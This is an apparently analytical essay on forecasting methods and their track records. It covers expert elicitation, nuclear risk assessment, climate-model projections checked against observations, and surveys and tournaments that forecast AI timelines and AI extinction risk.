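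For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5 per cent of the time, between the low and middle figures 45 per cent, between the middle and high figures 45 per cent, and above the high figure 5 per cent. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares actually observed over N questions. The organisers calculate

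2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and use a standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. They multiply it by an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

Here is an invented example with two experts and ten seed questions.

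| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Result of the formula | 0.89 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| Share of the weight | 97% | 3% |

B's ranges are narrower, but half of the true values fall outside them, when only one in ten should. If A's answers imply a 10 per cent chance that a seal will fail within a year, and B's imply 1 per cent, the weighted estimate is 9.7 per cent, while a plain average would be 5.5 per cent. Cooke also drops experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. He sets the cut-off at the level that gives the combined panel its best score. In 15 of the 45 panels, one expert received all the weight.

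The weighted combination beat both the plain average and the best single expert in 27 panels, and the plain average came first in only one. This is a weak test, because Cooke scored the combinations on the same questions he had used to set the weights. In a study of office rents, the researchers collected 15 results a year later that had not been used to score the experts. Over all 31 questions, old and new, the weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.82 and the plain average 0.005, although the plain average's middle estimates were slightly closer to the actual rents.

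Most panels judge things that nobody can look up a year later, so researchers usually hide some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and test on the hidden ones. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, did this for 14 studies in 2008 and found that weighting the experts beat the plain average in nine, a result that chance alone would match or beat about one time in five. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested 33 newer studies and found that weighting did better in 26, which is very unlikely to be luck. Weighting did better because it gave narrower ranges, though it was somewhat less well calibrated than the plain average on the hidden questions.

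Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 studies and tested whether some experts are really better than others by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from one another far more than the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that an expert's skill persists from one such question to the next, though Cooke and his collaborators have done much of the testing.

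Good performance on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know, doesn't show that experts will do as well on the questions that matter, which nobody can score. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this, and that no theorem guarantees that weighting experts by performance helps. General-knowledge questions can't replace technical seeds, because success on them doesn't predict success in an expert's own field. Even technical seeds can be badly chosen. A panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers fluctuated.

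A good calibration score can also reflect cautious estimates more than knowledge. Traders who forecast the next morning's opening of the Amsterdam stock exchange were very well calibrated, but their predictions were no better than a simple historical average. Cooke and Goossens say that where no relevant seed questions exist, the organisers should give up on scientific consensus and only survey opinion. That is awkward for anyone who wants to base policy on a panel's probability of AI catastrophe.

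### Numbers in use, and Fukushima

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its older engineering rules. This gave plant owners and inspectors a reason to argue about particular inputs and correct them. Risk assessment had been useful even before WASH-1400 was discredited. The study's team had traced the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor to a valve problem, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. That repair was worthwhile whether the total risk was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

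The NRC still uses expert judgement where data are sparse or do not apply, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) gives its recent instructions for doing so.

Critics still think the risk estimates are too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objected that plant studies assumed ageing did no damage, reactor vessels could not fail, and workers made far fewer mistakes than they really do. If so, a plant's owner could report a very low risk by leaving out some causes of accidents.

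The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 showed how much an omission from a risk assessment can matter. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later the tsunami it caused flooded the diesel generators. Some reactors also lost direct-current power, and three cores melted. An analyst who had multiplied the separate probabilities of losing the grid and the diesels would have got a tiny number, but the same earthquake led to both failures. Risk assessments had also usually treated one reactor at a time, whereas at Fukushima the same exhausted staff had to deal with several at once.

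The plant's defences assumed a tsunami of less than six metres, but the actual wave was about fourteen metres high. In 2008, engineers working for the owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated that a wave of more than fifteen metres was possible, but the company considered the result too speculative to act on without further study. A fault tree could have covered such a wave if somebody had included it and the regulator had insisted on an answer.

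The NRC kept using risk assessments after Fukushima, but it also took a precaution that did not depend on them. In 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power at all their reactors at once, whatever the cause. The owners bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where the same disaster was unlikely to destroy them all.

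## Climate projections and their checks against observation

Climate modellers also advise governments about future conditions that nobody has observed, and their field developed alongside World3. Carroll Wilson, a professor at MIT's management school, organised conferences on pollution and the climate in 1970 and 1971, and also got Forrester invited to the Club of Rome. *The World in a Machine* (Edwards, 2000) tells the two histories together because both groups used computers to simulate flows and feedbacks over time, and both struggled to find worldwide data. Within a few years most scientists had lost interest in World3, while climate models became the standard way to study global warming.

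### Physics, data and scale

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into boxes, often hundreds of kilometres wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them in steps of about half an hour of simulated time. Modellers start from quantities such as the strength of sunlight and the composition of the air, let the model run until its climate settles, and compare the result with the real climate. They can then add carbon dioxide and run it again. In the 1960s, most of these experiments produced between 1°C and 6°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the early models agreed on the direction of change but differed widely on its size.

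Hayes, writing in American Scientist, asked why policymakers take climate models more seriously than World3, which has a similar structure and projects just as far ahead. The main reason he gave is that physicists know how gases absorb radiation and how air responds to heating, whereas no comparable laws describe how birth rates respond to income. He also noted that a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, while several hundred have worked on climate models for decades, in competing groups under heavy public scrutiny. In one respect climate modellers have the harder job, because they have to accurately project a change of about 1 per cent in the Earth's average temperature, while World3 was only supposed to show general tendencies.

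The two groups also had very different data. Weather services had agreed to share observations in 1878, and military aviation in the Second World War added measurements from the upper atmosphere. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, scientists from some 50 countries set up chains of weather stations from pole to pole, and the continuous record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii dates from the same project. The World3 team wanted figures on pollution, farming and trade back to 1900, but its main sources, the United Nations and the World Bank, were only about 25 years old. Forrester didn't think this mattered much. He believed social scientists lacked theory and already had more data than they used.

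Climate models also share part of their physics with the programs that weather services have used for routine forecasts since the mid-1950s. Forecasters learn within days whether a program predicted a storm's path correctly, so their work constantly tests that shared physics. Such short forecasts barely test slow processes in the oceans and ice sheets, which matter most over a century.

Edwards adds that the observations themselves partly depend on models. Stations are scattered and satellites drift, so scientists use other computer models to fill the gaps and put the measurements on a regular grid. A modeller who checks a climate model against such a record is partly comparing one model with another. This is less worrying for surface temperature, where several institutes maintain separate records that largely agree.

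### Shared experiments and agreed words

The world-modelling teams at IIASA's conferences in the 1970s had each answered a different question, so nobody could compare their results. Climate modellers solved this problem with the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the 1990s and is now in its seventh phase. Dozens of centres run the same experiments with the same inputs, so any differences in their results must come from the models or natural variability. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups worked independently, because they share ideas and sometimes code.

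*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) describes a common experiment called a hindcast, which can start from conditions before industrialisation. If modellers have already adjusted the model to the history it is tested against, a hindcast has the same weakness as World3's match with 1900 to 1970.

Climate modellers also keep assumptions about society apart from the physics. One community writes scenarios of future emissions, and the climate centres calculate how the Earth would respond to each. The scenario writers in some ways continue the work of the futurologists. Edwards traces IMAGE, a Dutch model used for such scenarios, directly to Forrester's world models, and IIASA still uses a descendant of MESSAGE, the program from Hafele's energy study.

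The separation has a drawback. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that all the newest scenarios assume climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions. This assumption is least realistic in the hottest scenarios. World3, by contrast, tried to include such feedback. Hafele's team also left a feedback loop open, but mentioned it only in a technical volume, whereas the climate scenarios' designers discuss theirs in the main paper.

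The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Its authors assess published research, somewhat as the International AI Safety Report does for AI. Outside experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This process is slow and gives governments a say in the wording, but it also makes it hard for them to deny later that they accepted the findings.

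The IPCC also defines its words for uncertainty. In the 2007 report its working groups had used different scales and interpreted them inconsistently, and an outside review in 2010 made recommendations about this. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales:

- **Confidence** runs from "very low" to "very high". It depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far specialists agree.
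- **Likelihood** is a probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent and "unlikely" at most 33 per cent.

Authors can therefore report that experts agree but have little evidence, which a Delphi median can't show. In principle, readers can also use the likelihood terms to check the authors' calibration, which they couldn't do with Kahn and Wiener's "almost certain".

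### Seventeen old projections

The best test of a climate model is a projection that its builders published before the warming happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) collected 17 such projections from between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with temperatures from its publication up to 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much, and three projected too little.

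Hausfather and colleagues then asked how the projections would have done with the right emissions. They used "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The factor 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would bring at that ratio of warming to forcing. Suppose actual forcing grows by 0.4 units and temperature by 0.20°C per decade. The formula gives 1.85°C. A model that projected 0.5 units and 0.25°C also gives 1.85°C. It projected 25% too much warming only because its builders expected too much pollution.

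By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven that had failed now passed, but J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had passed, now failed. It had come very close to the actual temperatures because two mistakes cancelled out. Like other models of the time, Mitchell's left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made it warm too easily, but it also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

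The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 per cent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality. After correcting for this, the model was still about a fifth too sensitive (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). Wrong assumptions about emissions explain a little more than half of the error, and the rest is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

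That uncertainty makes "consistent" a fairly lenient standard, since a projection can pass because the data are too noisy to refute it. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The adjustment raised some scores and lowered others, but the average was 0.69 with or without it, so the case for the models doesn't depend on it. The 17 projections are not all independent, since three are Hansen's scenarios from a single model. One of the scorers also works at the institute where Hansen built that model, but the team published its code and data, so a sceptic can redo the calculation.

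The oldest projections are the most impressive because they correctly predicted that a trend would reverse. Around 1970, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, and anyone who extrapolated that trend would have been wrong. The modellers instead predicted warming. World3 also predicts a reversal, but that prediction is still untested.

### Adjusting for what people did

It is fair to judge a climate model by its response to emissions, because modellers can't know how much coal China will burn, and a government choosing an energy policy wants to know what each choice would lead to. But someone who wants to know how hot it will get needs the score without any adjustment for emissions, since wrong emissions can make a temperature forecast as wrong as bad physics can. Evaluations should report both scores, as the 2020 study does.

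*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) works out the general problem, mainly for epidemics. A projection can miss because the world did not follow the scenario or because the model is wrong, and the two errors can offset each other. In an invented example, a model projects 8,000 hospital admissions if half the population gets vaccinated. Only 40 per cent do, and 8,000 people are admitted, matching the projection. But if 6,000 would have been admitted at 50 per cent coverage, the model was 2,000 too high, and the low uptake offset the error.

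In a simulated epidemic with 50 locations, scoring whichever scenario came closest to reality gave biased results. Using the differences between locations to estimate what would have happened under each scenario worked better. Climate modellers have only one Earth and cannot make such comparisons, so Hausfather and colleagues had to assume that temperature rises in proportion to forcing. This assumption fails when a scenario departs too far from reality. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans keep warming because they respond slowly. Assuming proportionality then makes the model look too sensitive, and the scenario fails the adjusted test.

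The adjustment is easy to abuse. A forecaster who reruns an old model with the true inputs already knows the right answer and may be tempted to improve other parts of the model too. Forecasters can also decide afterwards which assumptions to excuse, until no result could count against them. *The Limits to Growth* had this problem because it made an exception for "major" changes without defining them. Researchers who pick the World3 run that best fits the data have a similar problem, since they choose the scenario by its results instead of its inputs, and with enough runs one will fit.

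Howerton and Lessler recommend that when modellers design scenarios, they choose measurable conditions and write down how they will evaluate the projections. AI forecasters could do this too. If a forecast assumes that computing power will triple every year, its author can publish in advance the model's predictions for a doubling or a quadrupling, and would then be committed to them.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

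Climate scientists now update such comparisons every year on RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* page. The January 2026 version put observed warming since 1984 at 0.23°C per decade. Hansen's middle scenario projected 0.29°C, about a quarter too much. The gap is smaller than the earlier 54 per cent partly because the comparison starts in a different year and partly because recent years have been hot.

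Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, written by Hausfather in December 2025, finds that the models used in the IPCC's 2021 report warm on average about a quarter faster than the world has since 1970, while the previous generation warms only about a tenth faster. The newer average is high because some of the models are extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. The IPCC noticed this and based its temperature projections on several kinds of evidence instead of the plain average. Over the past 15 years, however, the world has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, faster than most of the older models projected. Hausfather thinks that natural variability explains part of this and that it is too early to say whether the highly sensitive models were right.

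Errors also partly cancelled in sea-level projections. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the following thirty years. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the actual rise was 9 centimetres. The projection underestimated the melting of ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1 centimetre. The nearly correct total is therefore no reason to trust the projection's estimate of how ice sheets behave, which matters because they could add far more water later this century.

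The models have a weaker record on some other quantities. Spencer (2026), in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, calls it an "epic" failure that models show the air high above the tropics warming too quickly. The IPCC has acknowledged that most models do this, and RealClimate plots temperatures in the tropical atmosphere on the same page as the models' successes. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that researchers still struggle to use observations to narrow projections of rainfall, winds and extreme weather. A good record on global temperature therefore doesn't make the same models reliable about rainfall in one country.

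### The highest-emissions scenario

The fiercest recent dispute was about a guess at society's future coal use. In 2011 researchers at IIASA published RCP8.5, a scenario of a world without climate policy, which they placed at roughly the 90th percentile of such scenarios in the literature. Coal use had risen by nearly half in the previous decade, and RCP8.5 assumed about a fivefold increase by 2100. The IPCC's best estimate of the resulting warming was 4.3°C by the end of the century.

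Many research papers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", treating it as the likely outcome. In *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on scenarios, says it had "never been a likely outcome". Two critics had argued in 2017 that the return to coal was exceptionally unlikely, and emissions had already begun to flatten. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Their new highest scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100 (range 2.5°C to 4.4°C).

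President Trump announced in May that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had neither written nor withdrawn the emissions scenario in question, which relied on a bad guess about coal. Climate models still calculate about as much warming as before from the same emissions. Because modellers had kept the emissions scenarios separate from the physics, they could replace that guess without changing the climate models.

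But they had also made the scenarios easy to misunderstand by publishing them without probabilities, so readers who needed probabilities supplied their own. Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give any, because they consider the necessary judgements subjective and not widely shared. They do expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. Printing even this rough ranking next to every chart of RCP8.5 might have prevented some of the misuse.

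### Accepted science and slow policy

Governments were quick to pay for measurements. In 1972 the UN conference in Stockholm approved the global monitoring network that Wilson's conferences had called for, "with little discussion". The 1971 conference had estimated that an adequate programme would cost about $17.5 million a year. The models' good record has done much less to bring about emissions cuts, which cost vastly more and threaten powerful industries. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since the IPCC published its first report in 1990.

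Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is heading for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming, and that all the new scenarios significantly overshoot the 1.5°C limit governments had set as a goal. Even so, policy is one of the reasons the highest scenario became implausible. Unlike the American nuclear regulators after Fukushima, the IPCC can't order anyone to act, and the governments that approve its summaries line by line are free to ignore them.

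## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Nobody has equations for AI progress that compare with the physics in a climate model, so people who want a date for advanced AI still mostly ask experts, as Gordon and Helmer did in 1964. Some experts had offered dates earlier. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

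Muehlhauser (2016), who also studied Kahn and Wiener's record, read many of these predictions in context. He found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. Simon famously said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and some services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

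In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so most of the respondents were too optimistic, though they were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey conducted before 2005.

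### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known modern surveys. In 2016 and 2022, she defined an expert as anyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 21 per cent of the people she approached responded in 2016 and 17 per cent in 2022.

The newest survey in the series with published results dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues widened the pool to six publication venues and got answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. They checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare traits they could look up, and people who worry about AI may still be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire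 about it. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

Grace's team asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor", on the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
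|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. The date forecast for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the group asked about jobs had to consider particular ones first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a surgeon or a priest may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

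Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability of an event by certain years (which AI Impacts calls the "fixed-years framing") than when asked for the year by which the event reaches a certain probability (the "fixed-probabilities framing"). The fixed-years questions covered no more than fifty years, so for those respondents a date like 2116 is the analyst's extrapolation.

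*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the two steps behind such dates. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then combines the curves. Both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90, 30 and 30 per cent. An analyst who averages the answers will report a 50 per cent chance by 2040, while one who takes the median will report 30 per cent and a later date for reaching 50 per cent.

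People who cite the results often lose these details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than the survey's, and a difference in wording no larger than this moved the forecast date by decades.

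The most general question about extinction was what probability people put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Other participants were asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. These medians are inconsistent, since one cause of an outcome can't be more likely to bring it about than all causes combined. The two groups were different people, and many of them probably chose round numbers, but the inconsistency shows how rough the figures are. They are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but they give little reason to prefer an estimate of 5 per cent to one of 1 or 20 per cent.

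### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, tried to get participants to think harder about each answer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, who described the tournament together with the institute, says its four stages gave participants a reason to argue persuasively as well as to predict accurately. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 soon enough to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting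 what other participants would answer.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 12 and about 2 per cent.

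Sackman attributed the agreement in Delphi panels to group suggestion, but these participants saw each other's answers for months and mostly kept their own. That is reassuring about the procedure, though officials still have two estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

Wording may matter even more for very small probabilities. In work published in 2023, the institute found that people gave estimates of extinction risk many thousands of times higher when asked for a percentage than when asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and shown examples of rare events. People answering with a percentage rarely go far below 1%, even if they believe the risk is much lower.

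### How the near-term forecasts did

The tournament also included questions that came due within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in September 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

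Experts and superforecasters did worst at predicting when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given it an 8.6 per cent chance of doing so by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The median expert had expected it to happen in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, the gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

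The experts had given a gold medal a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups should now favour the experts by nearly four to one on questions of this kind. This doesn't show that the experts forecast well, since they too thought a gold medal very unlikely. Across all the resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate. The more accurate participants did not have noticeably different views on extinction, so the scores did not settle the main dispute.

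A different group did much better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

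| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
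| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The later figures for two of the tests include o3, an OpenAI model that raised the scores sharply around the time of the survey. Epoch considers the test forecasts mostly right. That judgement is a little generous for OSWorld, where Epoch's figure for the outcome rose from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after the analysis appeared. On the later figure, the OSWorld score improved over the year by about a third more than the median forecast implied.

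Revenue was the biggest surprise. The forecasters were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even someone who had started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected far more public alarm than there was. Epoch suggests that they did better on test scores partly because they had better data to extrapolate.

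People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of test scores again did not help in choosing between long-range views.

### The expert panel and the revisions of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, from April and May 2026. In that round, the institute asked about a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

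The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the expert medians were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50 per cent point at 2047. Headlines that give only "2050" leave out the condition. Multiplying the two expert medians gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

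The panel's expectations of AI had risen since the summer of 2025. Participants rated its likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, who had been slower to expect AI progress.

AI systems had nearly reached one of the survey's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the record at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

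The panel's disagreements are also large. In 2025 a quarter of its experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040 at 81 per cent or more. Another quarter said 30 per cent or less. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, found by AI agents, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

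Many individual forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026:

- Sentinel, a team of experienced forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered the change for Nextgov/FCW in November.
- In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an analyst at this AI safety organisation raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30, while calling such guesses unstable.
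- The AI Futures Project came to expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

These changes are not independent evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many of the November revisions followed a single METR report on the pace of research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are overreacting, and complains that they should have changed their minds months earlier. Forecasters who read the same report and each other's posts can share an error, as members of a Delphi panel can.

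### Too slow, after decades of too fast

Recent AI forecasts that have been scored mostly underestimated progress, although critics often assume that forecasters still expect too much too soon, as Simon and Good did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 also fell short. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

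The prominent predictions tracked by AI Forecast Ledger have done worse. By September 2026 the site had settled five, and four had failed because they were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its results provide little evidence about the accuracy of an ordinary expert's forecast.

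The evidence that forecasts of AI progress are too slow is weaker than it looks from the number of scored questions, because nearly all of the questions cover the same few years. If AI progressed unusually fast between 2022 and 2026, hundreds of forecasts would be too slow for that one reason. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that moving every date earlier by the average error would make the forecasts right. But the recent record is a good reason not to dismiss an early date as hype merely because the forecasters of the 1960s were wrong.

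### Sackman's charges today

Sackman complained in 1974 that Delphi's organisers never defined an expert. Grace's definition, someone who has published a paper on machine learning, is clear and easy to check, but publishing such a paper is not evidence of skill at forecasting or of knowing much about how a catastrophe might unfold. The expert panel's organisers instead sought people whom policymakers and other leaders "would be most inclined to consult", according to Gizmodo. This measures reputation, which is useful to know if officials will listen to these people anyway.

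Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted Grace's question on extinction. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical, and neither are employees of AI companies. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The staff know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work on them and may profit from their success.

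Forecasters now have little excuse for the vague questions Sackman disliked, at least over short periods. A forecast of the top score on FrontierMath, for example, can be checked with little dispute. Questions that rely on an organisation's own categories are riskier. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people manipulate others, but OpenAI dropped the category, so nobody could score the answers.

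Forecasting questions become vague again when they cover AI's effects as a whole. In 2025 the institute described three speeds of AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match for 2030. The average expert's answer for the fastest was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and Gizmodo repeated it. But if every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the fastest description, they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the mistake.

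The panel's question about 2050 has a related weakness. The panel votes on whether the predicted system exists, so the outcome depends on further opinion, as it did in Martino's check of old Delphi forecasts.

The record of short-range forecasting is a good answer to Sackman on validation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the analysis includes nothing comparable to a forecast for 2100.

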